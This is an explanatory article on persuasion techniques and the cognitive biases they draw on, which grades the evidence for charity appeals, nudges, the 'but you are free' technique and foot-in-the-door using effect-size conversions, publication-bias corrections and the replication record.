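# Cognitive biases used in persuasion: how strong they are and how to judge them

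## What persuasion techniques exploit, and how their strength is measured

Persuasion techniques are ways of wording, timing or staging a message so that more people go along with it. Salespeople, fundraisers and campaigners use them, and social psychologists have tested them in experiments since the 1960s. The usual explanation is that each technique exploits a cognitive bias, a regular slant in how people judge and decide. How much difference any of them makes is less settled.

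In a hypothetical example, a volunteer outside a supermarket asks shoppers for a small donation to a children's hospital, and 30 in every 100 give in response to a plain request. The volunteer could add that "even a penny will help", arrange for each shopper to see somebody else give first, or ask for an odd sum, such as 17 cents instead of 10. The volunteer could also use a technique called door-in-the-face, which here means asking for $1,000, waiting for the refusal, and then asking for $10.

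*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 systematic reviews of such methods, covering more than two million participants. If its averages held for these shoppers, either "even a penny" or the sight of another donor would raise the number of donors from 30 to about 52. The odd sum would raise it to about 57, though the experiments involved very small amounts, and door-in-the-face would raise it to about 36. Describing the good a gift does, rather than the harm that follows without it, would make no difference.

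Saeri and colleagues have low confidence in their overall average, partly because many of the reviews did not address publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more often than null ones. A technique can also attract more donors without raising more money. Adding "even a penny" to a request increased the number of donors but reduced the average gift by about as much, so the total barely changed.

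### Heuristics, biases and techniques

Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or not, that ignore part of the information. For example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This works well until the weather changes. People then make predictable errors, called biases, overestimating distances in haze and underestimating them on clear days. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which set off much of this research, described heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective", but also as a source of systematic mistakes.

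A patient who takes a doctor's word without reading the clinical trials is using a heuristic, or mental shortcut. It is a good one, since the doctor has probably read more of the trials and trusting the doctor saves the patient time. A heuristic can mislead when the cue it relies on is present without what that cue normally indicates, as when an actor in a white coat recommends a vitamin. How often that happens varies by setting, which is why Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier measure a heuristic's accuracy rather than assume it is flawed.

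Calling something a bias also assumes a standard of correct judgement. *Factors impacting effective altruism* re-examines biases in charitable giving, including a preference for one's own country and a habit of splitting gifts between charities. These are errors if the donor wants to do the most good per dollar, but may not be if the donor has another aim.

A technique is a feature of a request's wording, order or setting that the persuader can include or leave out, which makes it easy to test. It is much harder to establish whether the supposed bias explains the result. With door-in-the-face, people may agree to the smaller request because they want to repay the requester's apparent concession, or because they feel guilty about refusing the larger one. Counting how many people donate can't distinguish between these explanations.

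### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to shift what someone thinks, feels or does towards a chosen end. This definition covers both a doctor who explains a clinical trial and a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, says this can be done by exploiting heuristics or biases, or by misrepresenting information. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive scrutiny. Coercion differs from both because it takes options away.

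Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them face counterexamples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a phone, while defining it as any non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking. Framing is also hard to classify. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive and one who says that 10% die are both telling the truth, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation after hearing the survival figure.

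The volunteer's line "most people here have given today" is useful evidence if it is true and a trick if it is false, though the technique is the same. So we can't tell from a technique's name alone whether a particular use of it is manipulative. Knowing whether it is manipulative also doesn't tell us how well it works, because a manipulative message can fail completely.

### The principles and the judgement biases

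The best-known catalogue comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who, according to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, spent years training alongside salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters to see which levers they relied on. Cialdini first listed six principles and later added unity. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's own organisation, presents all seven as shortcuts for people with too much to decide:

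- Reciprocity: people feel they owe something to whoever gave to them first.
- Commitment, or consistency: people try to act in line with what they have already said or done.
- Social proof: people take what others do as a guide, especially when they are unsure.
- Authority: people follow those who seem credible and expert.
- Liking: people find it harder to refuse someone they like.
- Scarcity: people want things more when there are fewer to be had.
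- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as a family or a home town.

These principles mostly concern relations between people. Persuaders also draw on biases in how people handle numbers, descriptions and claims:

- Anchoring: a number that people see first pulls their later estimates towards it.
- Framing: equivalent descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices.
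- Defaults: people tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing.
- Repetition: a claim seems truer after people have met it before.

The lists name patterns but don't show how strong they are. They are also incomplete. For example, asking for 17 cents doesn't fit well under any entry; researchers think it works by interrupting a routine refusal.

The standard explanation for why such cues work on people who can weigh arguments is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. According to the model, people examine arguments closely when they have both the motive and the ability to do so. A shopper who is in a hurry, or does not much care, relies instead on cues such as the badge on the volunteer's jacket. The model therefore predicts that cues will have more influence on distracted or indifferent people, and that strong arguments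 will have more influence on attentive ones.

Saeri and colleagues report that, across 60 studies with 12,574 participants, pushing people towards quick, intuitive decisions had no effect on whether they gave to charity. Intuition and deliberation may usually agree about charity, or theories with two modes of thinking may not apply to donations. The result is only weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model, because the experiments tested whether intuition makes people more generous, not whether a badge or a queue of donors sways a hurried shopper more than a careful one.

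### Belief, promise and action

A persuasion technique can work in at least three senses: belief change, verbal compliance, and behavioural compliance. Belief change is a shift in what a person thinks is true or favours, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. Compliance is agreeing to or doing what someone asks when refusal carries no penalty, whether or not one's opinion changes. Saying yes is verbal compliance, and carrying out the request is behavioural compliance. For example, a shopper might give a dollar to get away from a volunteer collecting for a hospital, but think no better of the hospital. Another might leave fully convinced and promise to donate online, then forget.

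Akbulut and colleagues measured all three in their experiments. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then faced a commitment in principle, then one involving money. Many studies stop earlier, and Noels and colleagues warn that purely hypothetical intentions can predict real actions poorly. *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* (White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao, 2023) covers donations of blood, organs, time and money, and reports a correlation of .42 between intending to give and later giving, where 1 would be a perfect match. Intentions are therefore informative, but a technique's effect on promises to give can't be taken as its effect on donations.

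*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports five experiments in which presenting one identified victim reliably stirred stronger emotions but did not reliably increase donations. Saeri and colleagues nonetheless count presenting an identifiable victim among the best-supported methods of increasing donations. Part of the disagreement may arise because the review they rely on pooled intended donations with real ones.

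The difference between promising to donate and donating is easy to overstate. From a baseline of 30%, door-in-the-face raises the share of people who say they will donate to about 38% and the share who actually donate to about 36%. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the promises do not turn into donations, because the figure for actual donations is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. But the two estimates are only two points apart, and the plausible range for actual donations, about 29% to 42%, includes both the baseline and the estimate for promises. The results are therefore weak evidence that the technique increases donations, and equally weak evidence that it affects promises and donations differently.

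In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) treat beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable because earlier work found the same average effects for each. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing two versions of a message, since a version that does slightly better on attitudes will, on average, do slightly better on behaviour. But researchers can only learn how many people will act by counting actions.

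### From effect sizes to percentage points

The clearest measure for a yes/no outcome is the difference between two rates in percentage points. Ratios sound more impressive but are less informative. Influence at Work describes an experiment in which an earlier small favour led to a "400% increase" in homeowners willing to put up a large road-safety sign. Simply Psychology gives the rates as about 17% and 76%, a gap of 59 points. A rise from 1% to 4% would also be four times as many, with a gap of only 3 points.

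Most research papers, however, report standardised effect sizes. These allow a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies of one effect, to combine results from rating scales with results from donation counts. Three kinds of standardised effect size are common.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If a message moves average support from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.2. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

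The correlation r measures how strongly the outcome is associated with being in the treated group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference between the groups.

The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. At 30% the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. One review that Saeri and colleagues cite found an odds ratio of 1.39 for pictures of watching eyes near a donation request. That multiplies the odds to 0.60, which is a rate of 37%. Anyone who reads 1.39 as "39% more donors" will expect 42%. (The largest review of the same trick found almost nothing.)

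Putting every effect on the same 30% baseline makes them comparable. For a yes/no outcome and two groups of equal size,

r = (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

where p₀ is the rate without the technique, p₁ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. The formula is just the ordinary correlation with both variables coded 0 or 1. Because p̄ contains the unknown p₁, the easiest method is to try a value and adjust. For r = .08, try 37.6%. The average rate is then 33.8%, the bottom of the fraction is 0.946, and 0.076/0.946 = .080, as required. In the same way r = .14 gives about 43.5%. Near these rates the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so r times 100 is a fair first guess at the gain in percentage points.

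For d the route goes through the odds ratio:

log odds ratio = d × π/√3

With d = 0.44, the log odds ratio is 0.80 and the odds ratio is 2.22. This raises the starting odds of 0.43 to 0.95, a rate of about 49%. The conversion is approximate, and it assumes that people's inclination to give varies smoothly and that those above some threshold give. In *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, the guide to the effectsize statistics package, the conversion yields a d of 0.67 for simulated salaries whose true d is 0.72.

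One can also turn r into d, using r = d/√(d² + 4), and then follow the odds-ratio route. The answers differ a little:

| r | Equivalent d | Odds ratio | Rate from r directly | Rate through the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| .10 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| .20 | 0.41 | 2.10 | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| .30 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 59.8% | 57.3% |

A gap of one or two percentage points between the direct formula and the odds ratio matters little at a 30% baseline, but it matters more when few people would agree. If only 2% of people would give unprompted, r = .08 implies that the technique raises this to 4.9% by the direct formula but 2.7% through the odds ratio. A correlation from a study where a third of people agreed should therefore not be applied to a mass mailing that almost everyone ignores.

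O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 meta-analyses of message design choices, such as whether to use a story or statistics, and found a typical average r of about .10. Researchers call that small, but the conventional label is misleading here too. For the volunteer, it would mean nine or ten more donors in every hundred, nearly a third more than before. The figure also describes the difference between two messages, and O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that it doesn't measure how persuasive either one is. A study comparing two excellent appeals will find an effect size near zero.

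The conversion does not correct a poor estimate. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 100,469 people in 22 countries and found a correlation of r = .18 between social norms and giving. If that were the effect of a message about what others do, it would raise the volunteer's success rate from 30% to about 47%. But the figure also covers norms that people already held, which a volunteer cannot create on the spot, and the effect appeared only in published studies and in studies that were not preregistered.

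## How to grade the evidence for an effect

Converting a poor estimate won't make it more accurate, so it makes sense to check the estimate first. The five checks below go from the first study of a technique to its use on real behaviour.

### Five checks, in order

The first things to check are how many people took part in the original study, what the researchers asked of them and what counted as success. With 25 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant (chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time) only if d is above about 0.55. For the supermarket volunteer, that would mean going from 30 donors in a hundred to 54. A study this small can find either a very large effect or no clear effect, so it will usually miss a modest one.

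Direct replications, which repeat the procedure with new participants, are the next evidence to look for. The best are multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams follow one agreed protocol and report the result whatever it is. A replication that changes the procedure is less informative because critics can blame a failure on the change. According to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses*, a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments implies that simply averaging the published results would overstate effects by 100%. If nobody has replicated a study, half the reported effect is a reasonable first guess.

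If there is a meta-analysis, the next step is to read beyond its headline average. It should include an estimate corrected for publication bias, a measure of how much the effect varies from study to study, and a rating of the studies' quality. The quality rating matters because pooling fifty bad experiments gives a precise answer that may be wrong.

The fourth check is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the one that worked, which is called p-hacking. Lodder and colleagues pooled 246 experiments on money priming, the idea that reminders of money change how people think and act. They found positive results in 62% of the studies that weren't preregistered and 11% of those that were. But preregistration is still uncommon in psychology, as *Preregistration of Psychology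 Meta Analyses* notes, and researchers who depart from their plan can reintroduce the bias.

The final step is to look for trials that measured what people did, which are often scarcer than studies of what people said. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) had 78 comparisons for verbal compliance and only 39 for behavioural compliance.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

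- Well supported: independent teams have repeated the result, at least one of them in a large preregistered study or field trial. The pooled estimate stays clearly above zero after correction for publication bias, and the gain is at least 10 percentage points from a 30% baseline.
- Supported but small: the evidence passes the same tests, but the gain is below 10 points.
- Mixed: sound studies disagree, or different corrections disagree about whether any effect remains, or the effect appears in promises but not clearly in actions.
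- Not supported: large direct replications find nothing, or the apparent effect depends on studies too weak to trust.

The 10-point line is a convention and corresponds to an r of about .10 or a d of about 0.25. A claim about behaviour needs evidence from behaviour. The grade "not supported" covers techniques that fail and those that nobody has tested properly.

### How publication bias creates an effect

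Suppose that a technique does nothing, that many teams test it with 25 people per group, and that journals print only significant results in the predicted direction. The estimates of d will scatter around zero with a standard error of roughly

√(2/25) = 0.283

To reach significance, an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.283, or about 0.55. By luck, one study in 40 will do so in the predicted direction. The top 2.5% of a normal curve lies on average 2.34 standard errors above the centre, so the published studies will average

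2.34 × 0.283 = 0.66

An effect of d = 0.66 would raise a 30% baseline to about 59%. The published studies would all show a gain of about 29 percentage points, even though the true gain was zero.

Suppose instead that the technique has a real but modest effect (d = 0.2). Under the same rule, the published studies would average 0.69. (This average and the one for no effect both use the normal curve, and an exact calculation for samples this small gives slightly higher values.) The published average is therefore nearly useless for telling a modest effect from none. The two cases differ in how many studies fail, since about one in ten would now reach print instead of one in 40.

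P-hacking makes significant results much easier to get, so it can take fewer than forty attempts to produce each publication. In simulations, Friese and Frankenbach (2020) found that publication bias and p-hacking together can produce a significant pooled effect when the true effect is tiny or zero.

### Why corrections disagree

A sign of publication bias is that smaller studies show larger effects, because the bias inflates their results more. In the example with no true effect, published studies with 100 people per group would average an effect of 0.33, and those with 400 per group would average 0.17.

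A funnel plot makes publication bias visible. Each study is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical one. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones spread out below, which should give a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results were never published, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

Regression corrections, such as PET and PEESE, fit a line or curve relating effect size to standard error and take its value where the standard error is zero, as it would be in an infinitely large study. This works perfectly in the invented literature, since the published average is always 2.34 times the standard error and the line runs down to zero. In real literatures, small studies may have larger effects for reasons other than bias. For example, a team that approaches 50 people face to face may deliver a stronger treatment than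 one that sends 50,000 letters. The regression would correct for that difference as if it were bias and subtract too much.

Selection models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a null one, then give more weight to the kinds of result that seem to be missing. They have to assume a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually a normal curve.

A third family of methods, which includes p-curve, uses only significant results. These methods estimate the average underlying effect in the studies that produced those results, which is higher than the average across all studies run whenever some versions of a technique work better than others.

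Replication Index reports that different methods gave average effects from −0.27 to 0.55 for the same 116 studies of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The estimates differ partly because the methods average over different sets of studies, so an estimate near zero for all attempts and one of 0.55 for the successful ones could both be right. The rest of the gap comes from the methods' assumptions, some of which analysts can test but often don't. Quoting only one correction is misleading when corrections disagree this much.

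### The dispute over nudges

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open, such as a reminder, a rearranged menu or a pre-ticked box. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average d of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. An effect of 0.43 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 30% to about 48%.

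They did check for publication bias. Their funnel plot was lopsided, and effect size rose with standard error at a slope of 2.28, compared with 2.34 in the invented literature above, where nothing worked. They calculated that if the bias was severe, the average would fall to 0.03, or 0.08 in the corrected data. But they thought the plot only partly supported that assumption, and they kept the average without any adjustment for bias as their main result.

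Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined selection models with regression corrections, weighting each by how well it predicted the data, and the average effect fell to 0.04. With an effect that size, the volunteer would go from 30 donors to 31 or 32. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

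The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues is easy to misread. Their overall result was inconclusive, since the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence for an effect. In *Rejoinder*, a later reply to critics on Bayesian Spectacles, they wrote that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. They still think the literature should lower people's confidence in nudges, because only 21.5% of the effects are larger than a d of 0.3 after correction.

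Critics of both sides object to the average itself. By the original estimate of Mertens and colleagues, 95% of true effects would lie between −0.48 and 1.39, a range that includes nudges that backfire and nudges that work very well. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn of the blog Data Colada looked up the most extreme studies in the meta-analysis. The largest effect for a reminder came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect on the whole sample of 46, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, a d of 1.18. The largest effect on food choice, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served them bigger portions. The researcher behind that study replied that it involved no nudging.

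The usual way of pooling gives such studies a lot of influence. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, set out the random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between studies and weights each study by

1/(σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the study's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of true effects between studies. If τ² is zero, a study with 800 people per group counts 32 times as much as one with 25. Mertens and colleagues first estimated τ² at 0.23. With that value in the formula, the big study counts only about 1.3 times as much. The more the effects vary, the closer the result comes to a plain average in which small, biased studies have nearly a full vote.

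Maier and colleagues answer that an average is still useful for judging a single doubtful result. After combining the bedtime study with their estimate for similar nudges, they would expect a d of about 0.07 instead of 1.18. It is surely right to distrust a result from 20 teenagers, but how far to lower the estimate depends on whether the other nudges are comparable, which the original objection disputed.

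The latest dispute is over the models' assumption that nudge effects follow a normal curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the nudge estimates are positive. If the effects follow a symmetrical curve centred near zero, almost as many nudges do harm as do good, so most of the harmful results must have gone unpublished. But perhaps few nudges do harm, most do next to nothing and a handful do a great deal. The published estimates would look the same in either case, so the models can't distinguish between these explanations using those estimates alone.

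Replication Index instead estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60. This is a good reason not to say that nudges never work, but it is less useful to someone planning a campaign, who can't know in advance whether their nudge will be among the positive results.

The average effect of nudges could be anywhere from almost nothing to 18 percentage points, depending on assumptions we can't verify from the published studies. Defaults and reminders are both called nudges but have little else in common, so it is better to grade them separately.

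### "But you are free to refuse"

The second, much narrower case is the technique of ending a request with words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse". Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual introduced it in 2000 with an experiment in which the phrase raised compliance from 10% to 47.5%.

*The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The average effect was g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51), and it was stronger face to face. At that average, the supermarket volunteer would go from 30 donors to 49 by adding one short phrase. The meta-analysis was also preregistered, so up to this point the technique looks like one of the best available.

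But Fillon and colleagues also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Only seven studies had a low risk, and pooling them gave a g of 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That corresponds to 34 donors instead of 30, with a plausible range of 24 to 47. Seven studies are too few to rule out a useful effect, but these don't provide evidence of one.

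Most of the recent studies were also too small to detect the effect that an earlier meta-analysis had reported. Fillon and colleagues then used z-curve, a method that estimates what share of all the studies run, published or not, would reach significance. The estimate was 6%, and a technique with no effect would produce about 5% by chance. These doubts are hard to attribute to hostility, because Pascual, who helped to invent the technique, co-wrote the paper.

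The verdict is not supported. One large preregistered trial with real requests could change it.

### When a few laboratories supply the evidence

Guéguen is an author of many studies of compliance. Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017) examined this work in detail and counted ten or more empirical articles a year with Guéguen as sole author, and 20 in 2015. Many reported extensive fieldwork, sometimes with thousands of participants. Brown and Heathers found that ten studies had effect sizes, response rates and fieldwork arrangements that seemed implausible or impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author earns five expressions of concern* (2023).

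*Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen* (Darnon and Klein, 2019) describes an investigation that the two journal editors commissioned into six papers their journal had published. Several concerned compliance techniques, including an early paper on "you are free to" and two on foot-in-the-door, in which a small request prepares the way for a larger one. The investigators found errors in all six papers, judged that the findings of four might be unreliable, and recommended retracting two. Darnon and Klein instead issued expressions of concern about five, because they thought misconduct was too hard to establish in papers that old. Pascual wrote a correction for the "you are free to" paper.

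Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, but other journals have since acted on his papers. Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024) reports that *Social Influence* planned an expression of concern about his work on foot-in-the-hand, the technique of asking for money while already holding a few coins. In February 2025 *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five of his papers, two of them on whether a light touch makes people more likely to agree to a request. The journal's reasons included implausible methods and data, according to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025). Brown believes the same problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, perhaps a hundred or more.

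This matters beyond one researcher because flaws in individual studies carry over into any meta-analysis that includes them. Suppose that one laboratory ran 20 of 52 experiments and found an average d of 0.8, while everyone else found 0.2. With equal weights, the pooled result is 0.43, more than double what the other teams found. Corrections for publication bias won't fix this, because they assume that the published results are genuine and that others are missing. They can't detect data that nobody could have collected as described. A better test is to leave out each laboratory in turn and see whether the effect remains.

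Few meta-analyses report that test, but comparing results between countries can serve as a rough substitute. The pique technique is to ask for an odd sum, such as 17 cents. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* found an r of .27 across 17 comparisons, but the technique worked significantly better in France. This could reflect culture, the small sums involved or the teams who ran the studies. Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014) ran three studies in the United States for *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* and found that asking for $3.17 did not lead a significantly larger share of people to donate than asking for $3.00.

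## Commitment and consistency

The standard example of the commitment principle is the foot-in-the-door technique, which means making a small request and then a larger one. The technique is much older than Guéguen's papers on it.

A sign of this tactic is a first request that is very easy to grant and does the requester little good by itself. In *Techniques of Social Influence*, Dolinski (2016) describes a 1974 cancer campaign that asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker. Nobody refused, and those who had agreed gave more generously than others when collectors came round the next day.

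### The 1966 experiments

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, introduced the technique with two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, they telephoned 156 women chosen at random from the directory. The large request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. One group heard only that request. The other three had taken a call from the same "consumers' group" three days earlier. In that call, one group had answered a few questions about household soap, another had agreed to answer but were told that the caller was only lining up respondents, and the third had just listened to a description of the organisation.

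In the second experiment, a researcher first asked residents for a small favour, either displaying a three-inch sign or signing a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different person, who didn't know which request each resident had received, asked to put a very large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front garden.

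| Large request | Earlier contact | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Household inventory | Answered the soap questions | 52.8% |
| Household inventory | Agreed to answer, but was not asked any | 33.3% |
| Household inventory | Heard about the organisation | 27.8% |
| Household inventory | None | 22.2% |
| Lawn sign | Small sign, safe driving | 76.0% |
| Lawn sign | Petition, safe driving | 47.8% |
| Lawn sign | Small sign, California's beauty | 47.6% |
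| Lawn sign | Petition, California's beauty | 47.4% |
| Lawn sign | None | 16.7% |

The 59-point gap quoted in popular accounts comes from the one condition in which both the topic and the task matched. In the other three conditions the gap was about 31 points, and it made no difference whether the petition was about driving or scenery. The groups were also small, and the 59-point gap is between 19 people out of 25 and four out of 24. All the percentages in the table count people who said yes, so they measure verbal compliance.

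The inventory study offers some evidence against the idea that the promise itself makes people more likely to agree to a later request. Women who had agreed to answer questions, but hadn't answered any, were not significantly more likely to agree than the control group. With fewer than 40 women per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Many retellings also misstate who had agreed to the first request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology teacher's rereading of the paper, points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everybody they had approached, including people who refused the small request. In the inventory study, only about two thirds agreed to the soap questions, and nobody who refused them went on to let the men in. Their paper doesn't give the share who agreed to the first request in the lawn-sign study. Yet JoVE, a publisher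 of teaching material, describes the result as a comparison between people who agreed to the first request and people who declined it. Such a comparison would mostly reflect how obliging people already were.

Counting everybody is the right method, for the same reason that a drug trial counts the patients who stop taking their pills. But it hides how strongly the technique affected the women who agreed to the first request. If two thirds of the women answered the soap questions and they account for all of the 52.8% who agreed to the inventory, then about 79% of those who answered agreed to it. The fair comparison is with equally obliging women in the control group, of whom at most a third can have agreed.

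### Four explanations

Freedman and Fraser thought that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that when no outside pressure explains people's behaviour, they infer their attitudes from it, much as an onlooker would. The theory fits the lawn-sign study well, because a changed self-image could last two weeks and carry over to a stranger's request.

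It also predicts that payment should spoil the effect, since people who did a favour for money learn nothing about their own generosity. Dolinski describes a 1979 experiment in which Miron Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people to ask for a five-minute talk about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had talked for nothing, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of a control group and 33.3% of those who had been offered money. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, also measured self-image. People who received $1 for signing a petition about homelessness were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive.

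There are two good arguments that self-perception doesn't fully explain the effect. First, a bigger first favour should give people stronger evidence about themselves and so produce a bigger effect, but Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the early experiments and didn't find that pattern. Second, Dolinski (2009) observes that people ordinarily meet several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. It is hard to see why signing one petition should determine someone's self-image for a fortnight when they have since turned down a colleague and a street collector.

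A second explanation is that people want to be consistent and feel some discomfort when they act out of line with their past behavior, even if their self-image hasn't changed. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) report in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* that earlier work had shown the technique can be more effective with people who strongly prefer consistency. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the usual effect among students with a clear idea of who they are. Both explanations fit that result, since people need a fairly definite self-image either to update it or to live up to it.

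A third possible explanation is that people who have helped someone once feel committed to that person. This can't explain the lawn-sign study, where the second requester appeared unconnected to the first, but it may add to the effect when the same person makes both requests.

The fourth process, reactance, is the urge to resist when one feels pushed. It works against the technique and should be strongest when the same person asks for more right away. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both the delay (none or two days) and the requester (the same or a new one). Compliance exceeded the control group's in every combination except when the same person asked again at once. This may be why Dillard and colleagues found that delay made no difference on average, since averaging over all requesters would hide an effect that occurs only when the requester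 stays the same.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, adds conformity and attribution to the list and argues that all these processes operate together. Their balance would explain why some studies find an increase in compliance, some no change and some a decrease. This is plausible, but a theory with opposing forces can explain almost any result after the fact. Its practical use is in identifying when the technique is most likely to work, which is when people actually perform the first favour, receive no payment for it, and hear the second request later or from somebody else. An immediate second request from the same person can cancel the effect, and payment can reverse it.

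### What later studies found

Dillard and colleagues put the average effect at r = .17 even under optimal conditions, and concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public cause. If 30% of people would agree without the technique, that correlation means about 45% to 47% would agree with it. This gain would be useful to the supermarket volunteer, but it is much smaller than the one claimed in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance*, which says the technique "often doubles or even triples" agreement.

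There is some direct evidence that the foot-in-the-door technique works only for good causes. When Reingen and Kernan (1979) used it for a commercial request for information, compliance did not differ significantly from the control group's. But the technique seemed to work for the household inventory request, which was hardly charitable either.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports repeats of the 1966 inventory study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Fewer people also agreed to the request overall. The failures are better evidence about this particular script than about small favours in general, because people who would never let six strange men into their home will refuse whether or not they first answered questions about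 soap. Still, the failures show that the 1966 percentages can't be used as a guide to how well the technique works today. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski note that no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

A more basic objection is that a good deed might make people less helpful. In moral licensing, people who have just behaved well feel entitled to behave worse, so a shopper who wears the hospital's sticker might decide that wearing it is enough of a contribution. Consistency and licensing make opposite predictions, and for years separate groups of researchers reported evidence for each.

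*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 217 effects from both literatures, covering 31,242 participants who had first done, recalled or imagined something good. Participants reliably did more good afterwards only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. The effect there was g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), which would take the volunteer from 30 donors in a hundred to 49, with a plausible range of 42 to 56. Licensing was reliable only when the second behaviour was bad, such as cheating. That effect, g = 0.25, would raise the share of people who misbehave from 30% to about 40%.

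So a persuader who begins by asking for a small favour has little reason to fear licensing, because the later request is for something good. But merely reminding people of their virtue isn't a reliable substitute for asking them to do something. Ferguson and colleagues also looked at 132 effects of starting with a bad deed. People then did more good when the study gave them the chance (g = 0.27), and one bad act did not reliably lead to another. The researchers conclude that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

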